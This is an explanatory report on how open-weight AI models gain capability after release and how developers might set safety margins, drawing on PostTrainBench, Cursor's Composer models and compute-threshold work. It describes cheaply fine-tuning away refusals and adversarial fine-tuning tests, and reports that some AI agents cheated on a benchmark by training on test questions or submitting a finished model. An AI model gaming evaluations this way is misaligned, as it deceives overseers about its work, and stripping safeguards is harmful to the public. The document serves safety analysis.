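# Allowing for Later Capability Gains When Releasing Open-Weight AI Models

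## Why a released model can end up more capable than the one that was tested

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines, alter it and share the altered copy. DeepSeek R1, Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's gpt-oss are well-known examples. Before a release, careful developers test for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. These tests measure the model as it is at the time, but people can keep improving it after release, and the developer cannot stop them or take the model back. Every release decision therefore rests on some assumption, stated or not, about how capable the model will become.

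### Weights, and why publishing them is final

With a closed model, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and users reach the model through a website or an API (an interface through which other programs send it requests). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists increasingly open ways to release a model: hosted access, hosted fine-tuning (customers train a copy further on their own data while it stays on the developer's machines), release of the weights, and release of the weights together with the training data and code. Most models that people call open source are only open-weight, because the developer keeps the data and the training code. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) notes that an organisation can train someone else's published model further, but that changing the original mix of data or the architecture takes materials the developer may never have released.

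Publishing a model's weights limits what a developer can do if a problem is found later. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had over 3 million downloads a month at the time of the comparison. OpenAI could not have withdrawn that model in the same way. A developer can take down its own download page, which makes a model harder to find, but existing copies keep working.

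After release, the developer also loses the controls between the user and the model. A company that hosts a closed model can screen requests and answers with separate filter programs, watch for patterns of misuse and close accounts. It can also publish a filter with open weights, but the user can switch it off. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe release as one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later, but nobody can withdraw weights once they are published.

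Much of the case for open weights rests on the same freedom to modify a model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, used open-weight models to investigate a break-in to its servers by OpenAI's agents, because the guardrails on leading closed models had blocked the reverse engineering it needed. The winning team in a US government contest for automated cyber defence fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. A developer can't publish weights for defenders to modify without letting attackers modify them too.

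### How people enhance a model after release

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed techniques that improve a model after its initial training. The extra training typically took less than 1% of the computation of the initial run, so people who can't afford to train a leading model can still improve one. When someone applies such a technique to a model whose weights are already public, the gain is a post-release enhancement.

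Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and the simplest change a user with the weights can make is to train those refusals away. This adds no knowledge, but a model that used to turn down questions about making a toxin will then answer them as well as its knowledge allows. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", the common word for a model whose refusals have been removed. Developers have so far had modest success building refusals that survive such training. Casper and colleagues note that even a defence that withstands thousands of steps of further training may take minutes and tens of dollars to get past.

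Further training can also add ability in a particular field. Researchers fine-tuned PaLM, a general language model, on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers, cleaned to keep the mathematical notation intact. The resulting model, Minerva, did much better at mathematics. Outsiders routinely fine-tune open models in this way. The training recipe in *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) improved the scores of every open-weight model its developers trained on a decision-making benchmark.

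Fine-tuning of this kind gives the model examples to imitate. Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, needs only a way to score attempts. The model tries a task many times, a program scores each try, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Capture-the-flag exercises suit this method because the solver has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string, which a program can check. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that OpenAI trained gpt-oss on such exercises to estimate how capable an attacker could make the model.

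Other enhancements don't change the model's weights. A language model on its own only produces text, and it becomes more useful when software acts on that text. Tools are the things the model can use this way, such as a calculator, a search engine or a web browser. Scaffolding is the program around the model that passes it the results, keeps notes between steps, gives parts of a task to other copies of the model and tries again after a failure. One research group in the survey by Davidson and colleagues connected a model to robotic equipment for synthesising chemicals, so it could carry out laboratory work instead of only describing it.

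A user can also use more computation on each question. In majority voting, the model answers the same problem many times and the software submits the most common answer. If fifty attempts give 5 and twenty give 4, it submits 5. The review *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes that extra computation during use is an especially easy way to improve the performance of newer "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The same weights can therefore perform better for someone with a larger computing budget.

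Lastly, other models can make a released model more capable. A second model can act as a verifier, rating a hundred candidate answers and picking the best. A stronger model can act as a teacher. For example, researchers trained the much smaller Orca to imitate detailed explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Teaching can't improve the strongest model in existence, since there is no better model for it to learn from. But an open model published in January may improve because another company releases a better model in June, which no test in January could have included.

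Not everyone has the skill or hardware to make these modifications. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources close to those of the original developer. They add that the largest open models take substantial computation to fine-tune and even to run, so the risk at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors. But modified models spread as easily as originals. Once a professional team has stripped a model's safeguards and posted the result, an ordinary user only has to download it. The relevant capability level for a release decision is therefore the one that the most capable likely modifier can reach, even if nearly all users will never modify the model.

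### Three gaps between the test and later capability

Suppose a developer's testers find that a model solves 35% of a set of difficult security tasks, and two years later someone gets a model derived from the same weights to solve 70% of them. The increase can have three sources, each of which calls for a different remedy.

Some of a released model's extra capability may have been present during testing but missed. Elicitation is the work of drawing out the most a model can do in a test, and testers can fall short through poor prompts, too few attempts or overly tight time limits. They can also mistake a refusal for an inability, which is why Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends testing versions whose safeguards do not suppress their capabilities. The difference between what testers draw out and what the model can do is called the elicitation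 gap. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has observed that models which fail when tested without tools or scaffolding often succeed with a better set-up. *Frontier Lag* (2026) extends this observation to academic papers, arguing that a claim about what a model can do applies only to the configuration tested if the paper doesn't describe how the testers drew the capability out.

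More of the difference may come from methods that already existed at release but that the testing team didn't try. Developers have left many such methods untested. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models contained no test of a deliberately modified version, and to their knowledge only gpt-oss had undergone a fine-tuning test before release. Thinking Machines, the developer of the open-weight Inkling models, has since described its own fine-tuning test in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. Developers who test modified versions mostly try fine-tuning, although merging a model with others, compressing it or training another model on its outputs can also change its behaviour. Fine-tuning attacks alone vary in their data, length and settings, so a larger testing budget would leave fewer methods untried but could not cover them all.

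The rest comes from techniques that had not been invented when the model was tested. OpenAI's GPT-3 dates from 2020, but the paper that established chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model works through a problem step by step, came out in 2022. The technique needs no further training, but nobody testing in 2020 could have been expected to use it. Verifiers, which score a model's answers, also improved over time. A 2021 version learned from whether the final answer was right, and a 2023 version did better by learning from whether each step was right. Testing cannot measure this future-methods gap, so a developer has to forecast it. If the forecast is too low, the developer finds out only when a new technique shows that the model was released without sufficient safeguards.

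The distinction between the elicitation gap and the untried-methods gap is partly a matter of classification. For example, a missing web browser could count as bad testing or as an untried method. The distinction between these two gaps and the future-methods gap matters more, because more work before release can shrink the first two, while new methods keep arriving after release.

### The release decision as an inequality

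A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a rule requires stronger safeguards or forbids release. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the safety policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they commonly include such thresholds, along with conditions under which a company would halt its deployment plans. For example, a biological threshold might be the point at which a model gives an untrained person real help towards making a biological weapon.

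With a threshold in place, the condition for releasing weights is

$$C + A(t) < T \quad \text{for every time } t \text{ after release.}$$

Here *C* is the capability that the testers measured, and *T* is the capability threshold. *A(t)* is the enhancement allowance, the amount of post-release enhancement that the decision assumes people will have achieved by time *t*. It has to cover all three gaps. Suppose, using invented numbers, that *C* is 35 tasks out of 100 and *T* is 60. With an allowance of 20, the model reaches 55 and the developer can publish it. With an allowance of 30, it reaches 65 and the developer has to hold it back. The same test result can therefore lead to either decision, depending on an allowance that nobody measured.

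Developers have two broad ways of dealing with *A*. One is to keep a safety margin between measured capability and the threshold. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend that developers treat an open-weight model as crossing a given threshold at a lower measured capability than a closed one. The other way is to enhance the model before release and test the result, which moves part of the allowance into *C* because those gains are now measured. This works only for methods that already exist, so some allowance for future ones has to remain.

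The inequality helps a developer keep track of the quantities involved, but it can't determine by itself whether a release is safe. Adding *C* and *A* assumes that both are on the same scale, but a threshold is often described in words, and a gain in mathematics is weak evidence of a gain in virology. *T* can also change. Tse and colleagues make it depend on how well a society can absorb harm, so better cyber defences or stricter screening of DNA orders would raise it. Thinking Machines likewise expects that some models too risky to open now will become less risky as defences improve. The prospect of better defences is a good reason to wait before publishing but a poor reason to publish early, since the developer does not control whether they arrive.

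For a closed model, the condition has to hold only until the next evaluation. If users find a new technique, the developer can test again, add filters or restrict access. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues accept that a developer who monitors use may need a smaller margin. One of the company frameworks in the 2025 review provides for more frequent testing, or a changed alert level, if progress suggests that the margin is no longer adequate. Hosting is imperfect protection, since customers have used hosted fine-tuning to override a closed model's guardrails, but it does let the developer correct a mistaken allowance after release.

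Open weights remove that possibility. Because the weights don't change and published techniques stay public, *A(t)* doesn't fall, and the margin must hold indefinitely. A developer who discovers after a year that the allowance was too small can warn people, help defenders prepare, and apply the lesson to the next model.

Allowing for later gains therefore raises the questions of how much enhancement to assume and who decides. Google DeepMind's researchers concede that there is always some further way to improve a model's score, and that how much elicitation effort is appropriate remains an open question. Developers have largely set their own conditions for release. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, for example, has published rules on when it will restrict the release of model weights.

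## How much capability has been added to models after training

Anyone choosing an enhancement allowance needs to know how much capability people have added to models after training. The main survey dates from 2023, when a typical enhancement was a cheap addition to a model like GPT-3. In 2026, a company reported using about three times the original training compute to extend another developer's published model. The same year, researchers measured how well AI agents can train small open models without human help. Almost all of this work measures coding, mathematics and general knowledge, so it gives only indirect evidence about dangerous skills.

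### Measuring a gain in units of training compute

A ten-point gain may represent very different amounts of progress on a mathematics test and a coding test. To compare such gains, Davidson and colleagues asked by what factor training compute (the total number of calculations used to train a model) would have to increase to produce the same improvement. They call this factor the compute-equivalent gain. If a model with a web browser performs as well as one without a browser that was trained with five times as much compute, the browser has a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

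The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the score *p* of a model trained with compute *C*, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score *p\** of a model trained with the same compute, with the enhancement.
3. Use the benchmark's scaling curve, which relates scores to training compute, to estimate the compute *C′* at which an unenhanced model would reach *p\**.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

The third step is the hard one, because it needs models of several sizes that differ only in how much compute went into them. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had to read the curve off other people's results, sometimes from only two points. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, two points are enough:

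$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = R^{\,g/s}$$

Here *R* is how many times more compute the larger model took, *s* is the number of points it gained from that compute, and *g* is the number of points the enhancement added.

A 2023 verifier that learned from each reasoning step improved results on a mathematics benchmark by about 8 points over the earlier kind. In the same experiments, a model with roughly 200 times more pre-training compute scored 72%, 20 points higher than the smaller model. The verifier's improvement was therefore equivalent to multiplying pre-training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

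This result depends heavily on *s*. If the larger model had gained 10 points instead of 20, the same 8-point improvement would have given a result of 200^(8/10), or about 69. The verifier would be no better; extra training compute would raise the score less.

When Davidson and colleagues could not fit a curve, they looked for a small model with an enhancement that beat a larger model without it, which gives a lower bound on how much training compute the enhancement is worth. The 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, shown one or a few solved examples in its prompt, outscored the 175-billion-parameter version without examples on the SuperGLUE language tests. All the GPT-3 models were trained on the same amount of text, so their training compute was proportional to their size, and the solved examples were worth at least a roughly 26-fold increase in compute (175/6.7).

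These multiples can be converted into years of growth in training compute, which Heim and Koessler (2024) put at about fourfold a year in *Training Compute Thresholds*. A fivefold gain equals a little over one year of growth, and a twentyfold gain a little over two. The conversion is rough because it leaves out improvements in training methods, and because an enhancement often helps with one skill while more compute tends to help with many.

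### Gains and costs up to 2023

The table gives some of the estimates from Davidson and colleagues. All of them predate 2025 and concern models much weaker than current ones. The one-time cost is the compute for any extra training, as a share of the original training compute. The cost per use is a multiple of what the plain model costs to run.

| Type | Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Cost per use |
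|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Calculator, search engine, calendar and others (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | 1× |
| Tools | Web browser (WebGPT) | About 13 on answering questions | 0.01% | 1× |
| Prompting | A few solved examples | Over 26 on SuperGLUE; about 2 on some other tests | None | 5–50× |
| Prompting | Step-by-step reasoning | About 9 on several tests; much lower in a second estimate | None | Up to 10× |
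| Scaffolding | Agent that searches over possible actions (LATS) | Over 10 on short programs | None | About 80× |
| Choosing among answers | Verifier picks the best of 100 | Over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200× |
| Better training data | Carefully cleaned scientific papers (Minerva) | About 5 on general science; over 67 on hard mathematics | 10% | 1× |
| Better training data | Imitating a stronger model (Orca) | About 10 | 2.5% | 1× |
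| Better training data | Human examples and ratings (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 on following instructions; none on many language tests | 0.3% | 1× |

Most of the enhancements in the survey had gains above 5, but several make the model much more expensive to run. That expense matters much less to someone who wants a good answer to one harmful question than to a company with millions of users.

The individual figures are less reliable than the overall pattern. The estimate of about 9 for step-by-step reasoning came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training for its size. This made extra compute look less useful than it was, which inflated the gain. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with a different family of models, they got between 1.2 and 2 on most tests. On one test the larger model did worse than the smaller one, and the method produced a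 meaningless 0.05. Fitting a straight line to Minerva's mathematics results gave a gain of 1,200,000, which they call implausible.

There is also a selection problem, because people who invent an enhancement choose the benchmarks and are more likely to publish a comparison with a bigger model when it makes their method look good. Davidson and colleagues had no way to correct for this.

Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish when several enhancements target the same task, but too few studies measured enhancements both separately and together for them to test this. A developer who multiplies published gains together, counting two fivefold gains as a 25-fold gain, could therefore overestimate the total, while one who takes only the largest gain could underestimate it.

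### A company that kept training someone else's model

Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that later training usually used around 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. They concluded that counting this compute would make little difference to a model's total. Cursor, a coding company, has since far exceeded both percentages.

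Cursor's model Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said roughly a quarter of the final model's training compute came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor's own training. If so, Cursor used about three times as much compute to train the model as Moonshot did.

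Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company spent that compute. Cursor began with continued pre-training, in which the model kept learning to predict text, but now mostly from code. It then used large-scale reinforcement learning on programming tasks set in close copies of the environment its customers use.

Cursor then compared Composer 2 with Kimi K2.5. Where both exist, the table gives two baselines for Kimi, the score Moonshot published and the score Cursor got by running Kimi in its own scaffolding.

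| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's figure | Kimi K2.5, Cursor's scaffolding | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | – | 36.0% | 61.3% |
| Terminal-Bench | 50.8% | 47.3% | 61.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.0% | 65.1% | 73.7% |

The 25-point gain on CursorBench is the least useful for setting an allowance. Cursor wrote that benchmark from its own engineers' coding sessions and trained Composer in the scaffolding used for the test, so part of the gain comes from a better fit to one product. Terminal-Bench, a public set of command-line tasks, is a fairer measure. Composer 2 gained 14 points over Kimi in Cursor's scaffolding and 11 over Moonshot's figure. If Moonshot had allowed for a ten-point gain on Terminal-Bench after release, its allowance would have been too low against either baseline.

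On SWE-bench Multilingual, which consists mostly of fixing reported bugs, whether there was a gain depends on the baseline. Composer 2 scores 8.6 points higher than Kimi does in Cursor's scaffolding, but only 0.7 points higher than Moonshot's own result for Kimi. Cursor describes the two models as similar on this test.

According to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*, the next version of its model uses the same Kimi checkpoint. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that training used 25 times as many synthetic tasks and that the score on SWE-bench Multilingual rose to 79.8%. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's own share of the total compute at 85%. If that counts the Kimi base in the same way as Robinson's figure of a quarter did, Cursor had by then used nearly six times as much compute as Moonshot. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports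 that Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents.

A smaller experiment suggests why the extra compute kept helping. Cursor gave copies of an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family three different amounts of continued pre-training, then put each copy through the same reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards afterwards, so the gains from continued pre-training carried over to reinforcement learning within the range Cursor tested.

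Cursor's launch post for Composer 2 did not mention Kimi. Outsiders learned that Cursor had used it when a developer spotted an internal identifier in Cursor's API. Moonshot then confirmed this in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), welcoming the use and describing it as part of an authorised commercial partnership. Someone who modifies downloaded weights privately has no reason to announce it, so published gains are only a partial record of what people have done with open models.

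### AI agents that train small models

Few organisations can match Cursor's spending. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could improve a small open model on their own at low cost. Each agent received one of four base models, which had learned to predict text but hadn't yet been trained to act as assistants. The models had between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The agent also got a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one high-end graphics processor, at a rental cost of up to about $30, but no training data or starter code.

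In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make Google's Gemma-3-4B better at writing short programs. The agent searched the web for examples, wrote a filter to remove any that resembled the test questions, and started training on about 200,000 examples. When training hit its time limit, the agent cut the dataset to 20,000 and tried again, then fixed a loading failure caused by a missing configuration file. Gemma's score rose from 0% to 37.3% in a little over nine hours. The agent's own use of Claude cost $4.62.

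Across all four models and seven benchmarks, the best agent raised the weighted average from 7.5% to 23.2%. The developers' own finished versions of the same models averaged 51.1%. Rank and colleagues also raised the base models' average to 18.1% without further training, by putting a few solved examples in the prompt, a gain about two-thirds as large as the best agent's. Base models often score below their ability because they fail to answer in the expected format.

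Later systems have done much better on the same test. *AutoTrainess* (2026) gives an agent ready-made procedures for planning, preparing data, training and evaluation. *TrainExplorer* (2026), from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, Alibaba and other institutions, uses a team of agents that works from a library of more than 300 research papers. One agent selects promising methods, and others propose a change, carry it out and analyse the result. They alter one part of the training process at a time so that they can tell which change helped. Agents without this structure tend to settle on one training method and keep adjusting it.

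| Benchmark | Base models, standard prompt | Base models, with solved examples | Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | *TrainExplorer*, November 2026 | Developers' finished models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions (BFCL) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
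| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| Weighted average of all seven | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

By November, the agents' gains on school mathematics and programming were clearly too large for better prompting to explain. Their scores on competition mathematics, which requires long chains of reasoning, were still far below the developers' own results. Ten hours on one processor was enough to teach a small model a well-defined skill, but not nearly enough to make it a strong reasoner.

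Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, or by downloading the developer's finished model and submitting that. Rank and colleagues used another AI model to look for cheating, and replaced the score of any run it flagged with the base model's score.

### Scaffolding and repeated attempts

The same experiments show how much scaffolding matters, because researchers ran the same agent models, with unchanged weights, inside different software. *TrainExplorer* reports that GLM-5.2 scored 31.7 inside Claude Code, a general-purpose coding tool, and 39.0 inside the new multi-agent system. GPT-5.4 scored 19.0 in OpenAI's standard tool and 26.9 with *AutoTrainess*. Changing the scaffolding added 7 to 8 points in each case.

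The effect can differ between models. Rank and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 in OpenAI's own scaffold and 7.7 in the open-source OpenCode, while Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in OpenCode (17.3) and Anthropic's scaffold (17.1). A test in one scaffold could therefore understate one model's capability badly and another's hardly at all, and the tester wouldn't know which without trying several.

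The clearest numbers on repeated attempts still come from the 2023 survey. DeepMind's AlphaCode wrote many candidate programs for each problem and used tests to decide which to submit. Davidson and colleagues calculated that a version with 300 million parameters and a million candidates beat a version with 9 billion parameters and a thousand candidates. The larger model had taken about 100 times more compute to train, so making a thousand times more attempts made up for at least that difference.

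Repeated attempts help most when good ones are easy to recognise. A user can run a program against tests or try a stolen password, but a plan for making a dangerous substance has no such automatic check, so having a thousand candidate plans may be little better than having one. Majority voting needs no check, but its benefit varies widely. Adding it to Minerva's fine-tuning raised the estimated compute-equivalent gain from 67 to 2,400 on a set of university-level problems, but only from 5 to 6 on school mathematics.

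At least for coding, an attacker could combine further training with repeated attempts. Cursor saw both the average score and the best score over many tries rise throughout Composer 2's training. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already reach, in which case only the average score would have risen.

### Why the gains are uneven

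It is much easier to improve a model at one thing than at everything. Rank and colleagues found that an agent could train Gemma-3-4B to 89% on calling software functions, against 67% for Google's finished version, even though Google had far more compute and expertise. Google was building a general assistant, while the agent was training for a single benchmark and could use its score to check whether the model was improving. Such narrow gains still matter in a release decision, because a person who wants to misuse a model usually needs only one skill.

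Knowledge seems harder to add than skill. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pre-training. This fits the results on graduate-level science, where the best agents got about a third of the questions right, only nine points more than the base models did with solved examples in the prompt. It also fits Cursor's decision to begin with more pre-training to improve the model's knowledge of code. If the modifier has a small budget, a developer might therefore reasonably allow for a smaller capability gain when the danger depends on rare knowledge than when it depends on practised skill. The difference may be smaller for a modifier with Cursor's budget.

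Benchmarks also distort the size of gains. When models score close to a test's maximum, real differences between them shrink to a point or two. Cursor points out that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified and GPT-5 scored 74.9%, although the two are further apart on broader tests. Compute-equivalent gains overstate improvements on such tests, because if extra compute hardly raises a score, any enhancement that does raise it appears equivalent to an enormous increase in compute. On a nearly saturated test, a developer could therefore allow too little for later gains by measuring them in points, or far too much by relying on the compute-equivalent figure.

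How much a model can gain after release also depends on how much training it had before. InstructGPT's gain of over 3,900 came from giving GPT-3 its first training in following instructions, which developers now do routinely. A finished model's measured capability *C* already includes that gain, so it shouldn't count again in the allowance. The same applies to the large jumps in PostTrainBench, where the agents were mostly redoing work that the developers had already done on the finished versions. Composer 2 is better evidence about a finished model, and its gains on public benchmarks were smaller, at most 14 points, despite the much larger budget.

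Step-by-step reasoning helped large models more than small ones, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools. Results from models with a few billion parameters may therefore understate what the same methods would add to a model a hundred times larger.

### How fast a fixed set of weights keeps improving

Since *A(t)* has to hold indefinitely for open weights, a developer most needs to know how fast the same weights improve as people invent new methods. Davidson and colleagues left this to future research. They suggested tracking the best available compute-equivalent gain over time and comparing it with the progress from larger training runs. None of the later studies described here does that.

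PostTrainBench comes closest to a like-for-like comparison over time, because its four base models and ten-hour limit have stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, reached an average score of 9.9. Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, reached 17.1, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 23.2. By November 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 36.2 and the multi-agent system in *TrainExplorer* had reached 39.0. The score from ten hours of training on the same weights therefore roughly quadrupled in a little over a year.

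But 39.0 is still below the 51.1 that the developers' finished models had already achieved. So far the series measures how quickly cheap automated work is catching up with expert teams, and gives little evidence of how far the weights could improve beyond what those teams reached. The exception is function calling, where agents have already passed the finished models. A system that reads the research literature could also apply a newly published method to an old model without a skilled person's help, which is a reason to expect a shorter delay between a method's invention and its use.

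Composer's score on SWE-bench Multilingual rose from 73.7% in March 2026 to 79.8% in May. Cursor built both versions from the same Kimi weights but used more compute on the second, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better methods.

Davidson and colleagues could not say whether the total improvement from combining enhancements has a limit. They also did not estimate the cost of human labour, which for some enhancements is larger than the cost of compute. The step-checked verifier, for example, needed 800,000 human judgements. Direct tests of dangerous abilities are rare, and OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss is among the few.

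Measuring how quickly models gain capability after release would not be very difficult. Researchers could choose a few published models, fix a budget and a set of private tests, and apply the best known enhancements every six months. Until someone does this, developers can find evidence for an allowance that covers the first year after release, but very little for one that covers the fifth.

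## Safety margins set in advance

A developer that cannot measure later capability gains can still allow for them by setting a warning level below the capability threshold and publishing the weights only if the tested model stays under that level. The gap between the warning level and the threshold is the safety margin, which expresses the enhancement allowance as a number the developer can set before seeing the test results.

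### How to build a margin

The developer first needs a unit for the margin. Benchmark points are the simplest, since testers already have the scores. If the threshold is 60 tasks out of 100 and the margin is 20, the warning level is 40. Another unit is effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. Using half the compute with methods twice as efficient leaves effective compute unchanged. With a tenfold margin, a model at the warning level would need ten times its effective compute to reach the threshold. The developer can also state the margin in months of expected progress.

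The conversion between these units depends on the test. A 10-point margin corresponds to about 14 times the compute on the mathematics test in the 2023 verifier experiments, but it would correspond to much more on a test where scores rise more slowly with compute. A margin in points therefore means little unless the developer also knows how scores on that test rise with compute.

The developer then estimates how much people will add. Davidson and colleagues recommend that testers use the best enhancements available and treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Any known method the testers left out has to go into the margin, along with the methods that people will invent while the margin has to hold. If the developer expresses both as multiples of effective compute, the warning level is

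$$W = \frac{T}{K \cdot r^{H}}$$

Here *T* is the effective compute at which the developer expects a model to reach the threshold. *K* is the gain from known methods that the testers did not apply, and it is 1 if they applied them all. The yearly gain from new methods is *r*, and *H* is the number of years the margin has to last.

A developer can also build a margin into the rules for passing a test, without estimating compute. Davidson and colleagues suggest lowering either the success rate at which a task counts as passed or the number of tasks a model must pass before the developer treats it as having a capability. In 2023 Anthropic did both. It counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and an evaluation threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks.

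Suppose a model succeeds about one time in ten on 12 tasks out of 20 and always fails the other eight. A tester who required success on most attempts would record no passes. Under Anthropic's rule, which accepts a success rate this low, the model passes 60% of the tasks and exceeds the threshold. Accepting a low success rate makes sense because users can retry. If attempts are independent and the user can recognise a success, seven attempts at a 10% task give a 52% chance of at least one success, and 22 attempts give 90%. The rule gives much weaker protection against new skills. A model that fails a task every time scores zero on it under either rule, even if a week of further training would teach it the task.

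### A proposed buffer of ten times

Heim and Koessler proposed a specific margin, although they were writing about regulation. Some laws and government orders apply to models trained with more than a certain number of operations. Heim and Koessler argued that regulators should set that number by looking at the enhanced systems people use, such as ChatGPT, because a pre-trained model on its own shows only part of what it will be able to do. They suggested that regulators could add a buffer "of an order of magnitude or so" to allow for better enhancements in future. With that buffer, a regulator who expected models trained with 10^26 operations to become dangerous under current techniques would set the threshold at 10^25.

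A buffer allows for the better ways people will find to enhance models trained with the same compute. Heim and Koessler summarised the gains known at the time as equivalent to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They argue for a buffer of only about tenfold because they expect the gains to be limited, at least for the foreseeable future. Pre-training will probably continue to determine most of what a model can do, so enhancements are unlikely to let a model skip several generations. Some enhancements also work better on larger models, which makes it harder for a small enhanced model to catch up with a large one.

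That last argument is weaker for a release decision than for a compute threshold. It concerns how a model compares with larger models, and Heim and Koessler accept that enhancements can still raise its absolute capabilities. A published model could stay well behind the frontier and still cross a threshold that describes a fixed level of danger, such as being able to help someone make a weapon.

Cursor's work on Kimi K2.5 provides a rough check on the tenfold buffer. Based on the reported shares of compute, Composer 2 used about four times Kimi's training compute in total, and Composer 2.5 used between six and seven times. A tenfold buffer would have covered the added compute for both models, but would have left room for better methods to add only a factor of 2.5 for Composer 2 and 1.5 for Composer 2.5. The comparison is loose because Cursor focused its training on programming, and compute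 used for reinforcement learning may add more or less capability than the same amount used for general pre-training. Still, it suggests that one well-funded company can use up most of a tenfold buffer within months of a model's release.

A factor of ten also changes which models a rule covers. According to Heim and Koessler, as of July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above the threshold of 10^26 operations in a US executive order that has since been revoked. The EU's threshold of 10^25 already covered one officially reported model and, by outside estimates, several others, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a training run costs about $70 million at the higher threshold and $7 million at the lower one. Lowering a threshold by a factor of ten therefore brings in smaller companies, some of whose models will turn out to be harmless.

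Heim and Koessler could accept that drawback because they wanted a compute threshold to work only as a first filter. Crossing it would lead to notification and closer testing, and regulators could adjust the threshold as they learned more. A decision to publish weights is not followed by a similar second stage.

### How long a margin lasts

The following example uses invented numbers to show how the calculation works. A developer estimates that its threshold lies at 30 times the effective compute of the model it has tested. Methods that people already know, but that the testers did not apply, would recover a factor of 5. That leaves 30/5, or 6, for future methods. If new methods add the equivalent of 3 times the compute each year, the time until the margin runs out is

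$$\frac{\ln 6}{\ln 3} \approx 1.6 \text{ years.}$$

If new methods add 6 times a year, the margin lasts exactly one year.

The result depends as much on the gains from known methods as on the yearly rate. The table keeps the total margin at 30 and varies both, with the gains from known methods covering the range of 5 to 20 that Heim and Koessler gave.

| Gain from known methods | Left for future methods | Years at 1.5× a year | Years at 3× a year | Years at 6× a year |
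|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 6× | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 10× | 3× | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 20× | 1.5× | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

At a growth rate of 3 times a year, a developer who assumes that known methods add a factor of 5 when they add a factor of 20 has about four and a half months of margin instead of twenty. This is also the error that more testing before release can reduce.

Doubling the margin adds only about seven and a half months at a rate of 3 times a year, and less than five months at 6 times a year. To cover three years and a factor of 5 for known methods, the developer would need a margin of 135 (5 × 3³) at the slower rate and 1,080 (5 × 6³) at the faster one.

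Yearly rates like 3 and 6 describe AI development as a whole, in which companies buy more chips, train new models and improve their methods at the same time. Training compute alone has grown about fourfold a year. A fixed set of weights benefits from new methods and from whatever compute its modifiers use, but not from the larger training runs that produce its successors. Nobody has measured the rate for fixed weights. It could be well below 3, so the table includes 1.5.

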